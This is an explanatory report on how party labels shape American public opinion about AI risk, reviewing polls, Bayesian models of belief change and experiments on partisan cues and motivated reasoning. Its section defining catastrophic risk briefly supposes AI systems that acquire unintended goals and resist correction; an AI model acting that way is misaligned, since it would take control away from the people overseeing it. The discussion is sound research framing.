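# How partisan labels affect what the public believes about AI risk

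## The question and how belief change is measured

A party label, also called a party cue, is any information that ties a claim, a policy or a speaker to a political party. Political scientists study labels because people often answer a question differently once they know where their party stands. They have run many of their experiments in the United States, on subjects such as tariffs, the death penalty and vaccines, and the findings may not apply as well to countries with several parties or looser party loyalties. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject for this research, and Americans have had far less time to learn which party holds which view of its dangers.

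So far, ordinary Republicans and Democrats report similar worry about AI. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited. Climate change is also a forecast of uncertain harm, but it divides the two parties. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 68% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans expect global warming to threaten their way of life. In 2001, majorities of both parties blamed human pollution for the warming, but only 28% of Republicans do now.

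Would AI risk also divide the parties if politicians, activists and news outlets attached party labels to it? Agreement between the parties is already weakening on some questions. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold that view, though similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control.

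### Labels, identity and the risk itself

The clearest label is a named leader. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that President Trump has resisted a slowdown in AI development for fear of helping China. A Republican who reads that learns something about AI policy and also where the head of the party stands. An endorsement such as "House Democrats support the bill" shows where a whole party stands. A single word can also be a label. "Doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster, mentions no party, so on its own it only identifies a camp, but it would become a party label if one side's politicians took to using it against the other. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* treats slogans, talking points and political labels as shortcuts, because people gather only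 as much information as they think they need and a cue lets them gather less.

How much a party label affects someone's beliefs depends partly on partisan identity, a person's sense of belonging to a party, which is different from agreeing with its policies. Surveys measure it by asking people whether they usually think of themselves as Republicans, Democrats or independents. In the standard wording, which *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reproduces, partisans then say whether they are strong or not very strong Republicans or Democrats, and independents say which party they feel closer to. The answers form a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Anderson and Bishop counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it. A pollster who left them out could get a different party gap (the difference between Republicans and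 Democrats on one question) from the same interviews.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction. A poll question about "AI risk" may also cover separate issues, such as lost jobs, false answers or the electricity that data centres use. People could cause a catastrophe by using AI to design a pathogen or attack power grids, for instance. AI systems could also cause one themselves if training gave them goals their developers did not intend and they became capable enough to resist correction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. No such catastrophe has happened, so the public cannot check the forecast against a record. They can only judge the arguments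 and the people making them, and a party label bears directly on whom to trust.

### Dislike and disagreement

People can hold the same opinion and still despise each other's party. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarization and measure it separately from disagreement on issues, usually by asking respondents how warmly they feel toward the other side on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats rated their warmth toward the other party at 23 on average, and 252 Republicans rated theirs at 36. Yet both groups leaned pro-environment on a 1-to-5 scale of environmental attitudes, with Republicans averaging 3.73 and Democrats 4.15. The Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16, which implies a party gap almost five times the real one.

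Two groups that share a worry might therefore still come to disagree about it if one dislikes the other enough and learns that they share the worry.

### Shift, hardening and backfire

In a hypothetical survey, people rate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century, from 0 to 100. Before answering, one group reads an argument that the danger is serious. A second group reads only a label stating that Democratic leaders are raising the alarm. A third reads both, and a fourth reads nothing. The group averages below are invented.

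| Case | Nothing | Label only | Argument only | Label and argument | Effect of argument without label | Effect of argument with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shifts opinion (Republicans) | 40 | 32 | 50 | 42 | +10 | +10 |
| Hardening (Republicans) | 40 | 32 | 50 | 35 | +10 | +3 |
| Backfire (Republicans) | 40 | 32 | 50 | 26 | +10 | −6 |
| Plain party gap (Republicans) | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | +10 | +10 |
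| Plain party gap (Democrats) | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | +10 | +10 |

A label shifts opinion when it moves the average by itself, here from 40 to 32. In the shift row, the label doesn't change the argument's effect, which is 10 points with or without it. Someone who compared only the people who read nothing (40) with the people who read both texts (42) would wrongly conclude that the argument had almost no effect, because the label's 8-point drop offsets most of the argument's 10-point gain.

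Hardening means that the label makes people respond less to the same argument. The argument moves Republicans who have read the label by 3 points, when it would have moved them by 10 without the label. The measure of hardening is the difference between these two changes: (35 − 32) − (50 − 40) = −7. The final average of 35 is below the 40 of the people who read nothing because the label lowered the average by 8 points and the argument raised it by only 3.

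Backfire means that an argument moves people in the opposite direction to the one it supports. In the backfire row, Republicans who read both texts end 6 points below those who read only the label. The best-known real case, which *Nudges in a post-truth world* recounts, involves no party label on the argument. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave participants mock news articles implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. Conservatives whose article included an authoritative correction believed more firmly that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives whose article did not. But a year later, according to *Processing political misinformation*, the correction led conservatives to revise their belief in the right direction.

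The word "backlash" can blur these distinctions. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses it for reactions to political endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines. When unvaccinated Americans read that President Biden endorsed the vaccine, the share who said they were likely to get it fell by 9.7 points. Opinion moved in a direction Biden would not have wanted, but no argument backfired, because the endorsement gave no reasons.

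The plain party gap can stay the same even when beliefs change. If Democrats start 20 points above Republicans, the label moves neither party, and the argument raises both by 10, the gap is still 20. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people generally respond to persuasive information through this kind of parallel updating, with everyone moving in the same direction by about the same amount. A critic looking only at the gap might attribute it to stubbornness, though neither party in this example resisted the argument.

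### What a poll leaves open

A poll records what people think at one moment and cannot show why two groups differ. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Party labels could have produced these percentages, but so could the news liberals read, real events that alarmed liberals more than conservatives, or a change in who calls themselves liberal, since some people pick their politics to fit their opinions.

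A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read different texts. This spreads strong partisans, worried people and badly informed people roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is responsible. The control group, which reads no message or a neutral one, is the baseline. *A political spectrograph* used this method to test a party label. One version of its survey opened each political statement with the speaker's supposed party ("A Republican says") and the other left the party out. The label hardly changed where respondents placed the statements between left and right.

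Engagious, a message-testing firm, found in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that a case for worrying about catastrophic risk based on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but failed with conservatives. The firm did not test the same warning without the three names, so the result is hard to interpret. Conservatives may have distrusted these particular company heads, or they may have found the argument weak whoever made it.

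### Effect sizes

The effect size in a survey experiment is usually the difference between the average answers of two groups. A small change in wording can produce one, as Baxter-King and colleagues found in June 2021 when they asked about 31,000 Americans who should still wear masks in indoor public places. One of the three possible answers was that only the unvaccinated need to. For a random half of respondents, that answer began with the words "Following CDC recommendations", a reference to the national public health agency. In the control group, 23.7% chose that answer. The three extra words raised the share by 6 points, and by practically the same amount across the parties. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary across repeated samples, was 0.7 points, so the plausible range is roughly 4.6 to 7.4 points.

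Three months later the agency was recommending masks for everyone, and the same words raised support for that answer by only 1.5 points, from a baseline of 68%. An effect size is specific to the question and to when it is asked. Effects also shrink near the ends of a scale, because a respondent who already answers 97 out of 100 cannot rise by ten.

An average can also hide opposite changes in different groups. In October 2020 the same researchers told some respondents that President Trump had endorsed a vaccine, and willingness to take it fell by 9 points overall. Democrats accounted for the fall, while strong Republicans became more willing.

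Researchers need all four groups in the invented table to tell hardening from a shift. Ben Tappin and David Rand describe such a design in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* They and Adam Berinsky asked more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters for their opinions on 5 of 24 policy issues each. Voters answered after reading their own leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. The leader's position shifted opinions, but the researchers found no hardening.

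A study needs a very large sample to support a finding of no hardening. Suppose a label halves the effect of an argument. The change to detect is then half the size of the argument's own effect, and its standard error is twice as large for the same number of respondents, because measuring it requires comparing four groups instead of two. The study therefore needs about sixteen times as many people to detect the hardening as clearly as the argument's effect. In five experiments that gave people facts about the virus and vaccines, Baxter-King and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties' responses, but they could rule out a difference of more than 10 points in only three.

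### One exposure against years of it

Even large, careful survey experiments usually show each respondent one label, once, and record the answer within minutes. Outside the survey, people hear about a contested risk for years from the same politicians, broadcasters and relatives, and they learn which opinion their friends expect of them. Repetition may have an effect that a single exposure cannot, so experiments may underestimate the influence of labels. They can also overestimate it, because respondents have to read a message they would otherwise have scrolled past, with no rival message beside it, and some may choose the answer that makes their side look good without quite believing it.

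People in the control group may also have encountered the label before the experiment. Respondents who already know a leader's view learn nothing from a line that repeats it, so an experiment will find a small label effect even if the label changed their beliefs long ago. This is a serious problem for experiments on climate change. It is a smaller one for AI, because experiments can still reach many respondents at or near their first encounter with a label. The results are informative about first encounters but much less so about the effect of repeated exposure.

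Comparing experiments from different years does not fully solve this. Baxter-King and colleagues found that an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, raised willingness to take a vaccine by 5.5 points in October 2020. In April 2021 the estimate was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Trump had attacked Fauci in between, which might explain the change. But millions of people had also been vaccinated by then and were no longer in the sample, so the two estimates came from different groups of people. Tappin and Mckay (2026) observe in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of party cues varies dramatically by context, which is another reason not to apply an estimate from vaccines to AI.

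The effects of a single message can last. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports 20 survey experiments in which political information had positive, small and lasting effects that were similar across people. These experiments don't test the effect of a label that politicians repeat for a decade. The best available evidence on that comes from risks that have already been labeled this way, for which researchers have long runs of polls but no control group.

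## Three ways a label can change a belief

When a listener learns the party of someone warning about AI, she gets an argument and a label together. To work out the label's effect, researchers need a standard for how much the argument alone should change the beliefs of a person who only wants to be right. Most use Bayes' rule, a theorem about how probabilities should change given new evidence, and call a person who follows it a Bayesian.

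The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because one case in twenty goes one way and nineteen go the other. The listener multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and then hears a researcher warn that one is coming. She thinks the researcher would give this warning with probability 0.8 if a catastrophe were coming and 0.2 if not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so her odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. A ratio above 1 raises a belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

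A party label could change a person's belief about AI risk by serving as evidence itself, by changing how much they trust the speaker, or by making one view likely to hurt their standing with people they know.

### The label as evidence about the claim

Nobody can look into every risk, so it makes sense to rely on people who have. Suppose the listener is a Republican and learns, before she hears the warning, that her party's leaders have studied catastrophic AI risk and dismissed it. She thinks they would dismiss it with probability 0.4 if a catastrophe were coming and 0.8 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so her belief that a catastrophe is coming falls from 5% to 2.6%. If they would have dismissed the risk whether or not it was real, the ratio would be 1 and their view should not change her belief.

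She then hears the researcher's warning, which still has a ratio of 4, and her belief rises from 2.6% to 9.5%. The label has shifted her opinion but not the weight she gives the argument. The warning added 7 percentage points, though, and would have added 12 without the label, so researchers who measured only percentage points would mistake this for hardening. Beliefs near zero move by few points even when the odds quadruple, so studies of small probabilities need to compare odds as well.

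The same route can also cause real hardening. If the leaders had already heard the researcher's argument when they dismissed the risk, their verdict reflects it. A listener who trusts them then learns little from hearing the argument herself, much as a patient learns little from looking at an X-ray that a specialist has already interpreted for her. The listener could reasonably stay at 2.6%.

### The label as a discount on the speaker

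Now suppose the listener has heard nothing from her own party and the warning comes from a Democratic activist. She thinks there is a 75% chance that such a person would warn about AI whatever the truth, and a 25% chance that the activist is as reliable as the researcher. The probability of a warning is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80 if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.19, and her belief reaches only 5.9%. The label has removed nearly all of the argument's effect, and she has made no mistake if her estimate of the activist is fair.

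Distrust alone cannot lower her belief. If she were certain that the activist would warn whether or not the danger was real, the ratio would be 1 and she would stay at 5%. Her belief falls only if she thinks such speakers warn more often when there is no danger. She might suppose, for example, that activists promote remote disasters when they have nothing real to campaign about. If she puts the probability of a warning at 0.4 when a catastrophe is coming and 0.5 when it is not, the ratio is 0.8 and her belief falls to about 4%. This is an odd view of activists, but a Bayesian who held it would have to lower her belief on hearing them.

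| What the listener thinks of the speaker | Chance of a warning if catastrophe is coming | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning (from 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns mainly when there is danger | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 17% |
| 75% chance of warning whatever the truth | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 5.9% |
| 75% chance of staying silent whatever the truth | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 17% |
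| Warns slightly more often when there is no danger | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 4.0% |

A speaker who probably prefers silence is as suspect as the activist, but their warning keeps its full ratio of 4 because a bias toward silence can't produce a warning. This is the statistical case for a counter-stereotypical messenger, a speaker whose group people expect to hold the opposite view.

If two listeners both start at 5% and hear the same speech, the one who trusts the speaker can therefore end at 17% while the one who holds the odd view of activists ends at 4%.

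### Disagreement without bias

An old idea in political science is that party loyalty makes people absorb good news about their party and ignore bad news. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) points out that Bayesians would also produce much of the evidence for this, because Democrats and Republicans can start from different beliefs, trust different sources and want different things from a president. A better test compares partisans who are equally sure of their prior beliefs and find the source equally credible beforehand. If new information still moves them by different amounts, they are not following Bayes' rule.

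Their example is a supervisor who has heard from a dozen colleagues that an employee is doing badly, then hears from one more that he is very capable. She can reasonably conclude that the last report is probably wrong. Similarly, a person with strong views can find an opposing study unconvincing without being biased. In Gerber and Green's model, though, even an unconvincing report shifts belief slightly toward what it claims. The model therefore doesn't explain why someone would become more sure of their original view after reading only contrary evidence.

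Gerber and Green also used Gallup's yearly figures from 1953 to 1988 to compare changes in presidential approval among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The yearly changes in the two parties had a correlation of 0.77. If partisans filtered out bad news, their approval should have followed that of independents less closely when the news was bad for their side, but Gerber and Green found no significant sign of this. They had only 29 yearly changes, and they acknowledged that annual averages could hide short-lived bias. Approval of a president also differs from a belief about a risk, because it depends on tastes as well as facts.

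Bartels (2002) disputed this reading in *Beyond the Running Tally*. He argued that people's opinions should converge if they learn from the same events, so when partisans move in parallel and stay equally far apart, that is a sign of bias. Bullock answered the general argument in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009). He found that learning need not create agreement among Bayesians and that disagreement among partisans is "never clear evidence of bias". He thought most partisans were not Bayesians, although their reactions to new information came surprisingly close to the Bayesian ideal.

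The listener's arithmetic shows how a gap can grow without bias. Suppose a second listener starts at 20%, and both hear four independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| | Start | 1 warning | 2 warnings | 3 warnings | 4 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First listener | 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% | 93% |
| Second listener | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Gap in points | 15 | 33 | 34 | 17 | 5 |

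A pollster who interviewed them after the second warning would find that the gap had more than doubled, even though both had treated every warning the same way. They converge in the end only because the warnings are strong and all point the same way.

### How Bayesians can move in opposite directions

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two Bayesians who see the same evidence can update in opposite directions. In their simplest illustration, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better.

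If two people agree about how a piece of evidence comes about, and only the disputed claim affects it, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however far apart they start. Their beliefs can move apart when something else also affects the evidence and they have different beliefs about it, such as who plays white in the chess game or an activist's motive for warning about AI.

Jern and colleagues used this to reinterpret the best-known experiment on polarization. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side reported becoming more convinced of its original view. In one of Jern and colleagues' models, Alice gives an 80% chance to the death penalty being effective, but thinks that most experts disagree with her. If the experts are right,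 most studies support their view. If they are wrong, their prejudices muddle the results, and a study is equally likely to support either side. Two contradictory studies are therefore a sign to Alice that the experts are wrong and she is right, and her belief rises to 88%. Bob, who has the opposite beliefs, falls from 20% to 12%.

Nobody knows whether the 1979 participants reasoned like this, and Jern and colleagues say only that the data can't exclude it. Gerber and Green had a more basic doubt, because the experiment asked participants how their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after. Later researchers who measured opinion directly at both points mostly found no polarization.

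Jern and colleagues tested whether people can reason this way by giving 417 online participants a medical puzzle with four invented diseases in two classes. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, then two test results that pointed to diseases in different classes. In one condition, one test named a common disease in the likelier class and the other named a rare disease, so a Bayesian would dismiss the rare-disease result as an error and become more confident in the likelier class. When participants first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% of a control group whose test results named only the class. Without that prompt, the most common response in the same condition was to become less confident. So background beliefs changed how people read contradictory evidence, but many people did not reason as a Bayesian would.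 Participants had no loyalty to the invented diseases, so the experiment provides little evidence about what party loyalty adds. *Rational Irrationality* applied the same kind of model to climate change and showed that it can reproduce opposite reactions to the same evidence.

Under these models, polarization that a person can foresee in herself isn't rational. The standard assumptions require her belief today to equal the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, the listener expects the researcher to warn with probability 0.23 (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). A warning would raise her belief to 17.4% and silence would lower it to 1.3%, and the weighted average is 5%, her current belief. If she could foresee that a year among new friends would leave her more dismissive of AI risk, she should already be more dismissive, but people often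 can foresee this kind of drift in themselves.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), accepts that the standard assumptions make predictable drift irrational, but rejects those assumptions. His argument relies on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence to which the rational response is not obvious. Someone who searches an argument for a flaw and finds one knows what to conclude, but someone who finds none can't tell whether the argument is sound or they missed the flaw, so they should change their belief only a little. A person who mostly searches the other side's arguments for flaws can therefore expect to drift away from that side, even if each search makes their beliefs more accurate on average. Whether this drift is rational depends on whether it was reasonable to search one side's arguments harder, and on whether one is willing to drop the requirement that expected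 changes in belief average out to zero.

### The label as a social stake

A label can also influence a belief by changing the social consequences of holding it. If the listener's friends and relatives treat fear of AI as something Democrats have, she could lose their respect by taking the warning seriously. Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence by whether accepting it would set a person against their own group. It is a form of motivated reasoning, the broader habit of judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the law professor Dan Kahan tries to define and measure identity-protective reasoning, which he considers the source of lasting public conflict over facts that matter for policy. On the website of his Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan adds that few people define themselves by an ideology.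 He says the groups that matter are the people they share their lives with, and that political outlook is a convenient proxy for those ties.

Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) models motivated reasoning by adding a term to Bayes' rule. A motivated person acts as if she had received an extra signal in favor of what she would like to be true. Suppose the listener's wish to stay on good terms with her friends works like a signal with a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The researcher's warning has a ratio of 4, so the combined ratio is 0.8 and her belief falls to about 4%.

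A survey that asks for people's beliefs before and after a warning can record the same answers from a listener who distrusts the speaker and one who dislikes the conclusion. To show that a social stake is affecting beliefs, a researcher must either change the stake without changing the evidence or the credibility of its source, or test whether people respond to a message that carries no information for someone who only wants to be right.

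### Telling motivated readers from accurate ones

James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed research on climate opinion in 2019 and concluded that the evidence fits two accounts equally well. In one, people reject what they don't want to hear. In the other, they try to be accurate but differ over which evidence is credible.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), argued that the same problem affects experiments, even with random assignment. In one common design, participants read about a study whose methods stay the same but whose conclusion suits either their own side or the other. Kahan's experiments on risk are the best-known examples. Another design credits the same policy or claim to different parties. Tappin and colleagues argued that both designs change more than the reader's motive. Reversing a conclusion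 also changes how well it fits what the reader already believed, and changing the party also changes how reliable the source seems.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. She reads a study of the question and considers it equally likely that the study's method is always right or that it is no better than a coin toss. If the study finds that a catastrophe is coming, she should put the chance that the method is sound at 9%, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.09. If the same study finds no danger, she should put it at 66%. An experimenter might conclude from this difference that she was protecting her group, even though it came entirely from her 5% prior.

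Thaler's solution was to tailor each message so that its reader would consider it equally likely to be true or false. In June 2018 he recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept the 987 who passed attention and comprehension checks. They gave numerical answers to factual questions on politically charged subjects. One question gave the 2008 rate of murder and manslaughter, 54 per million Americans, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

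Participants then received a message that the answer was greater or less than their guess. It came from either "True News", which always told the truth, or "Fake News", which never did, and they had to judge which one had sent it. Someone whose guess really is the median of their beliefs expects both sources to report "greater" half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and neither message gives a Bayesian any reason to trust the source more or less. Participants who give their prior beliefs too much weight or are slow to change their minds would still treat the two messages alike.

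Participants nevertheless thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than a message that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, including whether scientists agree about climate change, and was larger for stronger partisans. Participants' ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

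He also tested explanations other than motivated reasoning. Some participants may have misunderstood what a median is, but the result held among those whose stated range was symmetrical around their guess. Others may have taken "Fake News" to mean media hostile to their party, but the way they revised their guesses did not fit that. He found no evidence that participants thought longer about welcome messages than unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average). His design still depends on people's first guesses being honest medians. He concedes that if people first gave a number less favorable to their party than they believed, then corrected themselves on the next screen, Bayesian updating would look like motivated reasoning.

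The experiment is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the effect is modest. On average, participants put the chance that a message came from True News at 57%. A 9-point gap around that average means that participants lowered the odds for an unwelcome message by a factor of roughly 1.2. The same factor would cut the warning's ratio for the listener from 4 to about 3.3, and her belief would reach 15% instead of 17%. This is a rough conversion from other topics. The effect could be much smaller for AI, where few people yet know what their group expects of them, or larger for a committed partisan after years of campaigning.

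### The case that motivation still matters

Bayesian accounts take prior beliefs and trust as given, but defenders of the motivated-reasoning account reply that both may be products of earlier motivated reasoning. A Republican who now thinks activists would warn about anything may have reached that opinion by dismissing their earlier warnings because of who their allies were. Thaler found some support for this. On political topics, but not neutral ones, participants gave 6 percentage points more credence to false messages, which pushed them further from the truth, than to true ones. If people's existing errors reflect what they want to believe, then some seemingly neutral priors come from earlier preferences.

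This matters particularly when a label leads listeners to discount the speaker. A single experiment may show that a listener adjusts sensibly for a source she distrusts, without showing whether her distrust is justified.

Researchers also disagree about whether careful thinkers are more or less prone to bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, gave Americans imperfect but informative signals about whether partisan political claims were true, then compared their updated beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking ended closer to that benchmark, and there was little sign that reflection made party bias worse. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found that higher cognitive ability improved people's judgments of news overall but sometimes strengthened motivated reasoning on particular topics. Motivated reasoning was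 stronger on complex topics and weaker among people with more trust in institutions. Catastrophic AI risk is a complex topic, but neither paper's results are about AI.

### Answers that people don't believe

So far we have assumed that the listener reports her real belief. She might instead believe 17% but answer 4%, because a survey is an easy way to support her side. Political scientists call this expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading.

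In 1980, with a Democrat in the White House, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that the economy had improved. In 1992, under a Republican, the pattern reversed. Gerber and Green asked in 1999 whether people also spent and invested as if they believed what they had told interviewers.

A more direct test is to ask everyone the same factual questions and promise a random half of them a small sum for each correct answer. Giving a wrong answer to support one's party then means forgoing money. If the party gap is smaller in the paid group, some of the original gap was not a difference in belief. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviews this work, in which small payments have cut party gaps substantially. It concludes that gaps in survey answers often do not reflect sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to say what they do reflect. Many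 respondents don't know the answer and guess in their party's favor. A Republican who doesn't know what happened to unemployment under a Democratic president may infer that it rose, without any wish to mislead the interviewer. Researchers can reduce such guessing by also paying people a little for answering "don't know".

Paying people for correct answers does not reveal their beliefs perfectly either. It may make them think harder, or lead them to give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct. Someone who doubts climate science, for example, may still know which answer earns the money.

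The bias in Thaler's experiment persisted even though more accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning a $10 bonus. Participants were also more likely to follow an uninformative message when it favored their party, which suggests that they trusted it more. If they had only been cheering for their party, they would have put a party-friendly number in their first guess and would have had no reason to move it further in that direction after the message.

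Even a sincere answer may not be a settled belief. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham 2023) found that people who said they were 100% certain of falsehoods about climate change, vaccine side effects and the death toll from COVID-19 changed their answers substantially over time.

Paying for accuracy is even harder with catastrophic AI risk, because researchers can't check an answer about what AI will do this century. They can pay for correct answers to related questions, such as what share of AI researchers in a given survey expected a catastrophe, or for accurate forecasts of events a few months away. But much of a party gap on the catastrophe question itself could still come from people cheering for their party, which payments can't remove.

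## What happens when a party label meets an argument

Most experiments on party labels use ordinary policy questions, such as welfare payments or offshore drilling, where readers can weigh what a proposal would do against who supports it. Researchers agree that labels shift opinion on these questions but disagree about whether labels also make people less responsive to arguments. Reduced responsiveness would be the worse problem for anyone warning the public about a danger, because people whose opinions have only shifted still respond to good arguments.

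### Party endorsement against policy content

In *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare proposal. Some read a plan that paid a family with one child about $800 a month, more than any real program. Others read a harsh plan that paid about $250. When the text did not mention parties, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. Other students also learned which party in Congress supported the plan, and they sided with their own party. The content of the plan made almost no difference to them, even when they thought about it carefully.

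In the last of his four studies, Cohen found that the party label changed what students assumed about the policy's facts and what moral values they saw in it. A liberal who learns that Democrats support a harsh plan might assume, for instance, that it protects the neediest families in some way the summary leaves out. The students denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people, especially their ideological opponents.

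Cohen's result looks like hardening, because the label removed an effect that the plan's content otherwise had. But his studies had only 28 to 79 students each, according to Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011). If 15 students read each version of a plan and their answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 0.55 points, and the experiment would often miss a true difference of one point. Cohen's evidence that the label had a large effect is therefore stronger than his evidence that the content stopped mattering.

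Donald Trump had publicly taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so researchers could attach his name to either side. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, chose ten such issues, including the minimum wage. They told some respondents that Trump held the liberal position, told others that he held the conservative one, and did not mention him to a control group. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position was attributed to him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives followed him most readily, though conservatives should have been the hardest to move to the left. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideological principle does. Respondents read no arguments about the issues, so the experiment measures how far a label can shift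 opinion without competing arguments.

Congress as a whole can have the same influence as a president. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* describes an experiment by Hill and Huber (2019) in which people who learned how the two parties had voted on a bill moved toward the position of their own party's representatives.

### What readers know about the policy

John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) compared the influence of a party label with that of much fuller information about a policy. Participants read news-style articles about changes to public health insurance. Bullock varied whether the change was liberal or conservative and which party's politicians supported it. The substance of the change influenced participants' opinions at least as much as the party did. He also measured how much they thought about the policy, and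 the label did not seem to reduce it. Bullock was still not especially optimistic, because people outside an experiment rarely know even a little about the policies they have opinions on.

People who know a policy's details might rely less on their party because they have more to go on, or because the details make them think harder. In two large experiments, Tappin and Mckay found that giving people policy information reduced the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that the effect varied by issue. It also raises the possibility that some people search the details for signs of which position suits their social group.

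Tappin and Mckay's finding also bears on hardening. In the invented survey, Republicans averaged 40 after reading nothing, 32 after reading only the label and 50 after reading only the argument. Suppose the argument also weakens the label, so that the label lowers opinion by 3 points instead of 8. People who read both then average 47. The argument raises opinion by 15 points among people who saw the label, from 32 to 47, but by only 10 points among people who didn't. So when the label opposes the policy, information that weakens the label must have a larger effect on people who saw it, which is the opposite of hardening. Policy details are not quite the same as a persuasive argument, but the finding makes general hardening less likely.

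Policy details help only people who can tell what those details imply. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* that party cues had less influence on policies that people could readily classify as liberal or conservative. Most people know which side usually wants higher welfare payments. A proposal to slow down AI is harder to classify, since it means regulating companies, which liberals tend to favor, and restraining large technology firms, which many conservatives distrust. A party label would therefore have more influence on what people think of it.

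### Polarized parties and disliked leaders

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found clear hardening in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They asked Americans about offshore drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Participants read one argument on each side, and the researchers chose some arguments to be strong and others weak. Some participants also learned which side each party took. Part of this group read that the parties were not far apart and that each had members on both sides, while the rest read that the divide was stark and that most members of each party agreed with one another.

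Participants who saw no party label generally sided with the stronger argument, as did those who read that the parties were mildly divided. Participants who read that the parties were starkly divided followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the resulting opinions. Both labeled groups knew where their party stood, so the difference came from how the divide was described.

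A Bayesian might also react to that description, because a party in which almost everyone agrees provides stronger evidence than a split one, at least if its members reached their views separately. But that would explain only why readers gave the party more weight, and not so easily why the quality of the arguments almost stopped mattering.

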